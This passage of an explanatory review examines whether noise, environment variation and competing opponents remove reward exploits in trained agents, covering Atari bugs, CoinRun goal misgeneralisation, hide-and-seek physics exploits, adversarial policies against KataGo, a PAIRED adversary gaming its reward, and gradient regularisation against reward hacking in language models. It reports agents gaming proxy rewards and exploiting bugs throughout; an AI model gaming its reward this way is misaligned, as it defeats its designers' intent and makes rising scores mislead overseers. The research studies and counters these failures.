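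The results also illustrate a general condition. Let S_E and S_H be the scores of the exploit and the intended behaviour without a disturbance, and let k_E and k_H be the fractions of those scores that remain when the disturbance is present. The exploit falls behind only if

k_E/k_H < S_H/S_E.

In Space Invaders, DQN scored 47 percent as much as the Brute without noise. With noise, the Brute kept 10 percent of its score and DQN kept 102 percent, so the ratio of the Brute's retained share to DQN's was about 0.10, low enough to put DQN ahead. The noise had to remove more than half of the Brute's score to change the ranking, because with half its score the Brute would have averaged 716 and still beaten DQN.

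Sticky actions separated the strategies so well partly because Machado and colleagues designed them to. One of their requirements was that the noise shouldn't hinder methods that don't depend on determinism. They rejected completely random actions because these can ruin competent play in games such as Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and one wrong hop can be fatal. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing before a hop lands, and the game will probably not repeat the hop before the agent reaches the edge.

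Machado and colleagues also considered randomising only the start of the game, which some researchers did by making the agent wait for up to 30 steps before its first move. The game is deterministic after that, so an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of moves for each starting point. They say that such methods still perform well with random starts, and that the initial wait has no effect in Freeway.

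Training with noise can also reduce performance somewhat. Hausknecht and Stone ran an earlier experiment on 61 Atari games, which Machado and colleagues reproduce. Agents that memorised sequences did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Agents trained with randomness handled it better but scored lower in the deterministic games.

### What Go-Explore kept and dropped

A deterministic game can still be useful for finding solutions. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that first searches for high-scoring sequences of actions without noise, then trains a policy to achieve similar scores when noise is added.

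During the search, Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations in the game and the best route it has found to each. It picks a situation, restores the saved state of the game and takes random actions for up to 100 steps. If it reaches a new situation, it adds it to the archive. If it finds a route to a known situation that scores more, or scores the same in fewer steps, it replaces the old route. Because it selects routes by their best result, a route that worked once by luck counts as much as one that would work every time.

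The researchers call the second phase robustification. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and practises, now with sticky actions, until it scores at least as much from that point as the route did. Training then moves the start a little earlier and repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. The agent is rewarded for its score, not for matching the route, so it can drop anything that doesn't help. In the experiments, policies dropped unnecessary moves such as detours into dead ends.

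One of the test games was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms. When the search had only the screen and the score as information about the game, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level. In 51 of these 57, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse", in which a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely in the level's last room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing.

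Robustification might have removed this exploit, but the researchers didn't test this. To stop the bug from inflating their scores, they discarded every route that hadn't reached the highest level in the archive, including all those that used the bug. Their final policies completed the first level 99.8 percent of the time and averaged 43,763 points, but they were never trained on a route that used the exploit.

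In another version, the search was given the current room and level, and it chose where to explore from by giving the most weight to situations on the highest level it had reached. The weight fell to a tenth for each level further back. None of the best routes in this version used the treasure-room bug, because routes that completed many levels scored more. The average best score was 148,220, compared with 57,439 in the first version. A better search for the intended behaviour therefore removed the exploit from the best routes without any noise.

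Robustification also failed on some routes that didn't use the bug, so a strategy's failure under noise is not evidence that it was an exploit. In Montezuma's Revenge, only 40 percent of attempts succeeded with a single route to learn from, while all five attempts succeeded with ten routes per attempt. In Pitfall, a game with 255 rooms and very few rewards, the full routes averaged 70,264 points, but the agents failed to learn them. The researchers then cut the routes to about half their length, with an average score of about 35,800. Agents trained on these shorter routes averaged 59,494 points, more than any route they had learned from. The researchers suspect that the full routes failed because some places in Pitfall look the same but require different actions.

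*First return, then explore* (2020) applied the method to eleven games. After robustification, the average score was higher in seven games, the same in one and lower in three. In Centipede it more than doubled, from 613,815 to 1,422,628, while in Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison mixes several effects, because the second phase is better at fine adjustments, and each policy learned from ten searches and could follow the best of them. The scores also don't show whether the Gravitar policies lost exploits or legitimate but difficult manoeuvres.

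*Go-Explore* also describes a way the whole method could fail. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy road, and there is a bridge some distance away. In a deterministic simulator, the search will eventually find a sequence of steps that passes between the cars. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. With noise, no policy can run across the road reliably, so robustification fails. The bridge would have worked, but the search did not keep that route. *Go-Explore* suggests keeping more of the routes found during the search, so that the agent can fall back on the bridge.

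### A bug that agents found despite sticky actions

The search in Go-Explore had no noise, so its results don't show whether adding noise from the start would prevent it from finding bugs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) used 25 percent sticky actions during the search as well. Its algorithm runs many copies of a game in parallel, and each copy takes mostly random actions for between 3 and 20 steps. If the player dies in one copy, the algorithm restores that copy to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of unfamiliar states.

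The search found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that Mhammedi and Cohan believe nobody had documented before. In one room of each level, the player can jump from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If the player touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can collect it again and repeat the exploit forever.

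Noise didn't prevent this, because the search keeps its best results. If sticky actions ruined the jump 95 percent of the time and 128 copies each tried it once, the chance of at least one success would be 99.9 percent, and the other copies could then continue from the successful one's state. The algorithm also stops a copy as soon as it gains points, so the next few actions can't undo the gain. Failures waste computing time but don't lower the score that determines which copy wins.

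Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the bug by making the search treat it as a death. They also guarded against the treasure-room bug when testing their final policies, by discarding any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. These policies had trained with sticky actions to maximise their expected score. The paper doesn't report how many games they discarded, so we can't tell how often, if ever, the exploit survived training. But the check suggests that the researchers weren't confident that noise would remove it.

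### The Q\*bert bug

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) provide better evidence on how often an exploit works. They trained neural networks to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the current network and adds random noise to all 1.7 million parameters of each copy. Each copy then plays one game, and a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies becomes the network for the next round.

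This training adds noise by perturbing each copy's parameters and by starting each game with a random wait of up to 30 steps. However, each copy plays only once, so one lucky game can make it a parent. If a bug worked in 1 percent of games, about eight of the 798 copies would trigger it and probably rank highest.

In one of three training runs on Q\*bert, the agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million.

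The final network played 30 games with different starting conditions and scored low in 22 of them, so the exploit worked at most 27 percent of the time. Its average score was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two training runs. The variation made the exploit fail in most games but did not come close to removing its advantage.

If the low scores were negligible, each success was worth about 987,000 points. The exploiting network would then average more than the better of the other two networks if the exploit worked in more than about 1.7 percent of games. But a player who cared about the typical game would prefer either of the other networks if it beat the exploiting network's usual low score.

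Sticky actions might have disrupted the exploit more than random starts. Machado and colleagues note that a perfectly timed sequence of actions can trigger a bug in Q\*bert, and warn that random starts leave such bugs available. If the agent had to choose ten actions exactly, each different from the one before, sticky actions would reduce the success rate from 27 percent to 1.5 percent. The exploit would then score slightly less than the other network's 16,673 points, assuming the noise didn't affect that network. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report how exact the jumps had to be, and didn't test the agent with sticky actions.

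The experiment also distinguishes tolerance of changes to a network's parameters from tolerance of noise in the environment. Earlier research had argued that evolution strategies favour networks with the first kind, since the algorithm scores altered copies, but left open whether those networks would also have the second. On some of the games, even the best networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found did not tolerate noise in the environment. One of them played Breakout by making a hole in one side of a wall of bricks and sending the ball through it, which is a good strategy and not an exploit, but it too lost quickly from some starting positions. It averaged about 106 points, with a standard deviation of 158.

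Another Q\*bert agent found an exploit that relied on an enemy's ordinary behaviour and the normal scoring rules, not a bug. The agent waited until the enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but got enough points for killing the enemy to earn a new one, and repeated the process. Varying the start would affect this exploit only by making it harder to get into position.

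### From simulators to robots

Experiments with real robots test Jakobi's argument for varying a simulator. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning. Muratore and colleagues describe the result as arguably the first successful transfer from simulation to reality. Jakobi's controllers later worked on two more real robots, but other controllers had failed after training in a simulation that was always noisier than reality.

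Researchers have since used domain randomisation for four-legged walking, indoor drone flight and object handling with a robot hand. These successes support the idea that varying the environment can remove dependence on particular features of a simulator. They don't show how many exploits there were to remove, because a policy trained without variation can also fail on a real robot for reasons unrelated to exploits.

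For example, Muratore and colleagues say that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's motor commands can be too weak to move the real robot. Errors in other parameters can make the robot unstable and endanger people nearby. The policy may also encounter a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. Often the policy doesn't transfer at all, rather than just succeeding somewhat less often.

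Randomisation can also leave an exploit in place. The number of simulations needed to estimate an average score grows exponentially with the number of parameters that vary, so Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few important ones. An error in any other part of the simulator then stays the same in every episode. Physics engines also differ in their numerical methods and contact models, and Muratore noticed the effect when moving a policy from one engine to another. Varying the friction in one engine doesn't change its numerical method, so a policy that depends on an error in that method could work at every friction setting and fail in another engine.

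Designers usually draw new parameters once per episode. Changing them at every step would make learning much noisier and can produce impossible situations. If the cubes in a stack changed size while their positions stayed fixed, they would overlap or float apart. Muratore and colleagues note that drawing parameters once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification. It also gives an agent a whole episode to find out whether the current version has a bug and, if so, to exploit it.

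Without enough variation in a simulator, an agent can learn an exploit that works only there. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate part of the game Doom, then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. According to their account, reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs in some episodes, and that made fireballs disappear as they formed. The agent had access to the network's internal state, which made this manipulation easier. The exploit would fail in the real game, where fireballs don't disappear, but nothing in the simulator penalised the agent for using it.

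Training in the real world doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator whose signal would repeat steadily 25,000 times per second. They withheld the capacitors that engineers would normally use for timing. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled its output for only 2 milliseconds at a time, and the signals were steady enough over such short periods to score well.

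The exploit depended on interference from other equipment, which an engineer would normally treat as noise. A longer sampling period would have lowered the circuit's score, and testing it in a room without computers presumably would have too. Both would change the conditions that made the score misleading, whereas adding random errors to the measurements would also have lowered the score of a real oscillator.

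### Exploits that need little precision

In NetHack, players explore a dungeon to find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so agents train and compete in widely varying environments. Bringing the amulet back is so rare that rewarding it alone would teach an agent nothing, so designers usually reward the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and progress down the dungeon.

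Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over again. Variation between dungeons didn't remove this exploit, because monsters appear in every dungeon and an agent can wait for them near the entrance. The variation probably hurt the intended behaviour more, because an agent that goes deeper has to find its way through unfamiliar levels, manage its food and equipment, and deal with new dangers, all of which are harder in a new dungeon.

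The StarCraft II agents that farmed their enemies' shields also used a strategy that tolerates mistakes. Their reward counted every hit point or shield point an enemy lost. If an enemy has 100 hit points and a 100-point shield, killing it straight away earns 200 points, but letting the shield recover fully five times first earns 700. If half the agents' shots missed, both strategies would take longer, but there would still be more points to collect from an enemy whose shield recovers.

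Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers patched this exploit, the agents learned to run out of bounds so that the game's built-in program took over. The order is uncertain, because Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that this happened in their first experiments, which didn't use the additional rewards for damage. In either case, fixing the reward for damage would not have stopped the agents from running out of bounds. Foerster says the rewards kept going up and the team thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing.

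Action noise would probably have made the second exploit more attractive. An agent that sometimes moves in the wrong direction takes longer to leave the area but gets out eventually. Noise in the agents' own actions then no longer matters, because the built-in program gives the orders. Agents that stay and fight as intended would do worse throughout the battle, because they have to control each unit precisely and coordinate with one another. No one has reported testing this, but in terms of the earlier condition, k_E would be close to 1 while k_H would fall, so the exploit's relative score would rise.

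### Randomness as a source of reward

In one experiment, random changes in the environment created the exploit. Whidden (2024), whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which players may take tens of thousands of actions to reach a major goal. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen wasn't similar enough to any of them.

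At first, this helped the agent leave the starting room. Outside, it stopped in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and people walking around. These moved independently and kept producing new combinations, each of which could count as a new screen. Watching them earned rewards more easily than travelling to the next town.

The reward lasted because the scenery could form so many different pictures. If eight parts of a screen each have four possible appearances and change independently, they can form 65,536 pictures. If all eight changed in step, there would be only four, and the agent would soon run out of rewards. The random movement of the scenery therefore made the exploit rewarding, and more of it would have increased the reward without helping the agent reach the next town.

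Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map. This works only if new places differ from the stored screens by more than the animations do. In Pitfall, many rooms look alike, and the version of Go-Explore that shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels found only about 22 of the 255 rooms and no rewards. A version that kept more detail found up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

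Newer methods have the same weakness. Mhammedi and Cohan measure a screen's novelty by how badly a neural network predicts the screen's features, and the error falls as the network sees similar screens more often. They warn that the measure can still rate random observations as highly novel for a long time. This mattered less in their Atari experiments than it did in Pokémon, because the algorithm compared novelty only between copies of the game with the same score.

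### How often the coin has to move

Variation works best against shortcuts, because a shortcut's only advantage over the intended behaviour is usually that it is easier to learn. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In normal training levels, the coin is always at the far right.

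In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places that it could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end of the level, sometimes touching the coin on the way but often missing it. They also found that the agent's estimate of its future reward rose much more when it was about to reach the far wall than when the coin came into view.

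The agent had trained on many levels with different arrangements of platforms and enemies, so a general lack of variation was not the problem. But running right led to the coin in every level. The researchers found the same thing in a maze game. Each maze had a new layout, but the cheese the agent was meant to find was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

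The researchers then trained a series of CoinRun agents, moving the coin in a different share of the training levels for each, and tested them all on levels where the coin was placed at random. They counted two kinds of failure: missing the coin and going to the end of the level, and dying or getting stuck before reaching either. The first kind became less common as the share of training levels with a moved coin increased. A commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that moving the coin in just 2 percent of the levels cut these failures to about a third.

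A small share of levels with a moved coin can have such a large effect because the shortcut has no advantage in score in the other levels. Suppose that the coin moves in 2 percent of training levels, and that an agent running right touches a moved coin by accident 30 percent of the time. The agent then misses the coin in only 1.4 percent of all training levels. But an agent that looks for the coin, and is equally good at avoiding obstacles, gets the same reward in the ordinary levels and doesn't miss the moved coins, so those few levels determine which agent training favours. The Q\*bert exploit, by contrast, still scored far higher than normal play despite failing in at least 22 games out of 30, because each success was worth so much more.

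The calculation changes if looking for the coin is harder than running right. The same commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin moved in more of the training levels. adamShimi guessed that this might be because an agent learns from a few moved coins that running right isn't enough before it is competent at anything more complicated. If looking for the coin made the agent fail in an extra 3 percent of levels, running right would score more on average until the coin moved in about 4.3 percent of levels.

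Designers also have to vary the right feature. In another maze experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so it couldn't learn to go to one corner. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star. The target in training had always been both yellow and a gem, so seeking yellow and seeking gems had earned the same reward. Gems of several colours would have penalised an agent that looked only for yellow, but the designer would have had to realise beforehand that colour might be a problem.

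## Whether opponents remove exploits

An opponent that learns gets more reward whenever it finds something that makes the other player lose, so it doesn't depend on the designer's foresight as environment variation does. If robustness removes exploits, competition should be especially good at removing them.

### Risky rushes in StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player can build up an economy before fighting, or spend almost everything on an early attack, called a rush. A rush often beats an unprepared opponent, but if it fails, the attacker has the weaker economy. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a group of AlphaStar agents that first imitated human players and then trained against one another for 14 days. Early on, they favoured very quick rushes with Photon Cannons (armed towers) or Dark Templars (invisible fighters). Later, as counter-strategies emerged, the agents dropped these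 rushes for other approaches, such as building extra workers to gain an economic advantage.

This supports the view that robustness removes fragile strategies, but it is only indirect evidence about exploits, because a rush wins the game within the rules, which is what the designers wanted.

Competition can also make a risky strategy rare without eliminating it. Suppose a rush wins 90 percent of games against an unprepared opponent and 20 percent against a prepared one. Preparing uses up resources, so steady play wins 50 percent of games against an unprepared opponent and 60 percent against a prepared one. If the agent never rushes, opponents do best not to prepare, which makes rushing the better strategy again. The two sides are in balance when the agent rushes in one game in eight and the opponent prepares in half of its games. The agent then wins 55 percent of the time, and neither side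 can win more often by changing only its own strategy.

### How league training works

The simplest way to give an agent an adaptive opponent is self-play, in which it plays against its own latest version. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the drawback. An agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, forgetting each answer as it moves to the next. Playing all its earlier versions equally often helps prevent such cycles, but a rare, effective counter-strategy then appears in so few games that the agent can ignore it.

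Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by matching agents more often with opponents they found difficult. If w is an agent's current chance of beating a given opponent, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)^p,

where p sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. Suppose that a rush beats 99 opponents 95 percent of the time and one opponent only 10 percent of the time. If the agent meets them all equally often, the rush wins about 94 percent of its games. With p = 2, the one difficult opponent supplies about 77 percent of the games, and the rush wins only about 30 percent. A strategy that beats everyone 80 percent of the time now looks much better. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to worst-case selection.

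Their system, called the league, trained three kinds of agent, all of which started by imitating human games:

1. Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35 percent of their games against the current main agents and 50 percent against saved players from the whole league. The other 15 percent are against old main agents that they can no longer beat and old main exploiters.
2. Main exploiters play only against main agents and look for their weaknesses. When an exploiter beats all the current main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy of it. It then resets the exploiter to its starting point, so that it can look for a different weakness.
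3. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. The system saves copies of them under a similar rule, but resets them only a quarter of the time.

League training keeps saved copies of agents, and these copies never change. If a main agent learns to stop a rush and later forgets how, the saved rusher starts winning again, and the main agent plays against it more often. Exploiters don't have to be robust themselves, so league training deliberately preserves fragile strategies to make the main agents less vulnerable to them.

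The final version of AlphaStar trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. Its main agents reached ratings above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. The main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against separate test opponents that followed particular human strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents became more robust. However, AlphaStar played humans anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't measure how well someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 to the first AlphaStar agents, then beat a prototype that had trained for only seven days. After the final version's release, he said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

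A league's exploiters can punish only the weaknesses they find. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league modeled on AlphaStar's, with one main agent and four exploiters. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of unit. The exploiters may not have found a good counter, or the attacks may have been hard to beat with the race the agents played. According to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, exploiters trained to pursue particular goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, so AlphaStar's league probably missed some.

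### Physics bugs in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Agents can lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the opposite. Neither team earns or loses points during the first 40 percent of a game, when the seekers can't move and the hiders can prepare.

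After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to use ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had found an exploit, though the researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and "surf" to the hiders' shelter.

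The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter, which shows that opponents can learn to counter a physics bug. But the defence was incomplete, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Random variation in the playground didn't prevent surfing either, and versions without randomly placed walls never reached the surfing stage.

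The seekers could not counter some of the hiders' exploits. In early versions, the playground had no boundary, and the hiders could grab a wall and run away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but according to OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, they learned it only in rare cases. Both could be true if the hiders discovered the strategy in few training runs but always won once they had. The researchers stopped it by enclosing the playground and penalising agents that went too far outside.

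The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Without ramps, the seekers could not climb into a shelter or get onto a box to surf. Competition therefore gave the hiders a reason to use one physics bug to stop the seekers from using another. Dharna and colleagues mention no counter-strategy or patch for this exploit.

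In a variant of the game, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders used the preparation period to push the seekers into a corner and trap them behind boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The rules kept the seekers still during this period, so they could not resist until they were already trapped. The researchers also tried penalising hiders that went near the outer wall. The trap emerged after about 35 billion steps of experience with no penalty, 70 billion with a penalty after the preparation period, and 140 billion with a penalty throughout. In the last case, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

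### Adversarial strategies in Go

The strongest evidence that competition can leave serious weaknesses in place comes from Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups they surround. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far better than any human. An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and even ordinary self-play should find and fix the easiest weaknesses.

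Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. An adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, although its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

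However, the researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and this adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99 percent chance of winning, and it often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how the second adversary did against the original KataGo at different amounts of search.

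| Search steps per KataGo move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 percent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 percent |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 percent |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

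The adversary loses to amateurs who have no chance against KataGo, so its success depends heavily on the opponent. Its strategy doesn't require inhuman precision, however. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

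The adversary's designers wanted it to beat KataGo, so it isn't gaming its objective. But its success shows that a flaw can persist through a vast number of games against a very strong opponent. In self-play, KataGo's opponent presumably had the same blind spot and so had no incentive to aim for these positions.

After KataGo's developers learned of the attack, they added it to training, starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from December 2022 in positions where the attack was under way. The existing adversary gradually stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half the computing power of its original training. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 steps, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 steps. It still captured rings, but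 in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained adversaries. One adversary won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 search steps. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and another to the training data, but a new adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 search steps. The new attack used a larger, oblong ring, which a human player could still handle easily.

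These win rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so training on the attacks probably made new ones harder to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that with much more of this training, finding an attack might eventually require too much computation. By May 2024, the training had removed particular versions of the attack but not the general weakness. A designer who tests only against the old adversary would wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

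### An adversary that took sides

Designers can also train an opponent to create difficult conditions for an agent. PAIRED, a method described by Dharna and colleagues, uses a level generator and two game-playing agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to make robust. The generator and the antagonist are both rewarded for

R_A − R_P,

where R_A is the antagonist's score on a level and R_P is the protagonist's. The protagonist tries to reduce this difference. An impossible level gives both agents a low score, so it earns the generator little. To do well, the generator is supposed to produce levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist hasn't yet mastered.

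The method's developers tried it on a simulated robot, with an adversary that changed the resistance of one joint while an agent controlled the robot. Training failed. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

Suppose the antagonist scores 80 under fair conditions and the protagonist scores 60. The adversary's reward, which is meant to produce robustness, is the difference of 20, and it falls to zero as the protagonist catches up. The adversary can game this reward by helping the antagonist score 95 and holding the protagonist to 5. It then earns 90, and the protagonist can do little to reduce that.

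Dharna and colleagues didn't fully establish how the adversary recognised the agents, but they suggest that the two may have started to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. If the adversary did recognise them this way, fixing the sequence of forces before either agent moved, and using it for both, should have prevented the favouritism. But the adversary would then have been less able to respond to an agent's actions.

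### When an opponent has no reason to object

In a zero-sum game, an opponent always has a reason to stop an exploit. But it must also find an effective reply, which KataGo failed to do in self-play, and the rules must allow that reply in time, which they didn't for the trapped seekers.

An opponent may have no reason to disrupt an exploit if its reward doesn't conflict with the exploiter's. The circling boat in CoastRunners never finishes the race, so a rival trained to finish first would gain nothing by driving into the lagoon to disturb it. More skilful rivals would make the race harder to win but might not stop the boat from circling.

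An opponent may benefit from the exploit. Suppose two StarCraft II teams have regenerating shields and earn points only for damage. If each team holds back long enough for the other's shields to recover, both can score more than they would in a quick battle. Training them against each other could make this arrangement more stable, because a team that ends the battle early gives up future points.

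A designer could try to restore the conflict by rewarding the opponent for exposing exploits, but would still need information from outside the proxy reward to decide when to give this bonus.

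## Whether exploits in language models sit on sharp reward maxima

Wilke and Adami observed selection for flat maxima in digital organisms, but such selection removes exploits only if exploits tend to sit on sharp maxima. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits in language models often do, and that training can avoid many of them by keeping to regions where the reward changes slowly. Their evidence is a proof under simplifying assumptions and experiments on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

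### Measuring whether a reward is accurate

The argument is meant to cover three kinds of proxy reward. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program, such as a verifier. A model judge is a second language model that reads an answer and gives it a score. A reward model is a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score R, and predicts that people will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

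σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 to an 88 percent chance. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) over many pairs. A low loss means the scores predict people's choices well.

A reward model can be accurate on the answers it learned from and inaccurate on those the policy writes later. Ackermann and colleagues would therefore like to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of the Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers. But measuring that loss would require new human comparisons throughout training. They replace it with a quantity that the training program can compute by itself, and maximise

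J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J(φ) is its expected proxy reward, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇J(φ) shows how steeply the expected reward changes as the parameters change. This method is called gradient regularisation.

### From small gradients to accurate rewards

The first of the proof's three steps is the standard result that penalising the gradient in optimisation favours flat maxima. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, flat or sharp, but training uses random samples, so it usually stays near the top rather than exactly on it. If a peak has curvature c, the slope at a distance x from the top is cx. At a distance of 0.1, a flat peak with curvature 1 has a slope of 0.1, and a sharp peak with curvature 100 has a slope of 10. The penalty is γ times the squared slope, so with γ = 0.001 it is 0.00001 on the flat peak and 0.1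 on the sharp one.

The next step goes from parameters to outputs. At a flat maximum, a small change to the parameters shifts the policy's outputs a little and costs little reward, so similar outputs must mostly get similar scores. To make this precise, Ackermann and colleagues treat an output as a point in space, equal to a mean output plus random noise Z with a normal distribution. Suppose that parameter changes up to a certain size can move the mean by a distance D, and lower the expected reward by at most ℓ. Suppose also that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most M per unit of distance. The slope at the mean output is then at most

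G = ℓ/D + MD/2 + M·E‖Z‖.

Call two outputs a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. The first proposition limits how often the policy produces such pairs. If K/δ is larger than G, then

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2P(‖Z‖ > r), where r = (K/δ − G)/M.

For example, suppose outputs vary along a single line with a standard deviation of 0.5, and M = 1, D = 1, δ = 1 and K = 2. At a fairly flat maximum, with ℓ = 0.1, G is about 1.0 and sharp pairs make up at most 9 percent of all pairs. With ℓ = 0.4, the limit is 32 percent. The result depends heavily on the smoothness of the proxy. If M were 2, the proposition would give no useful limit in either case.

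The last step goes from sharp pairs to errors in the reward. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, two outputs within δ of each other can differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When the proxy reports a much larger difference, it must be wrong. The second proposition says that if K > Lδ, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair).

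Let L = 0.5 in the same example. People then prefer either output of a sharp pair at most 62 percent of the time, but the proxy predicts that they prefer one of them at least 88 percent of the time. The excess loss is at least 0.043 if 32 percent of pairs are sharp, and at least 0.012 if 9 percent are.

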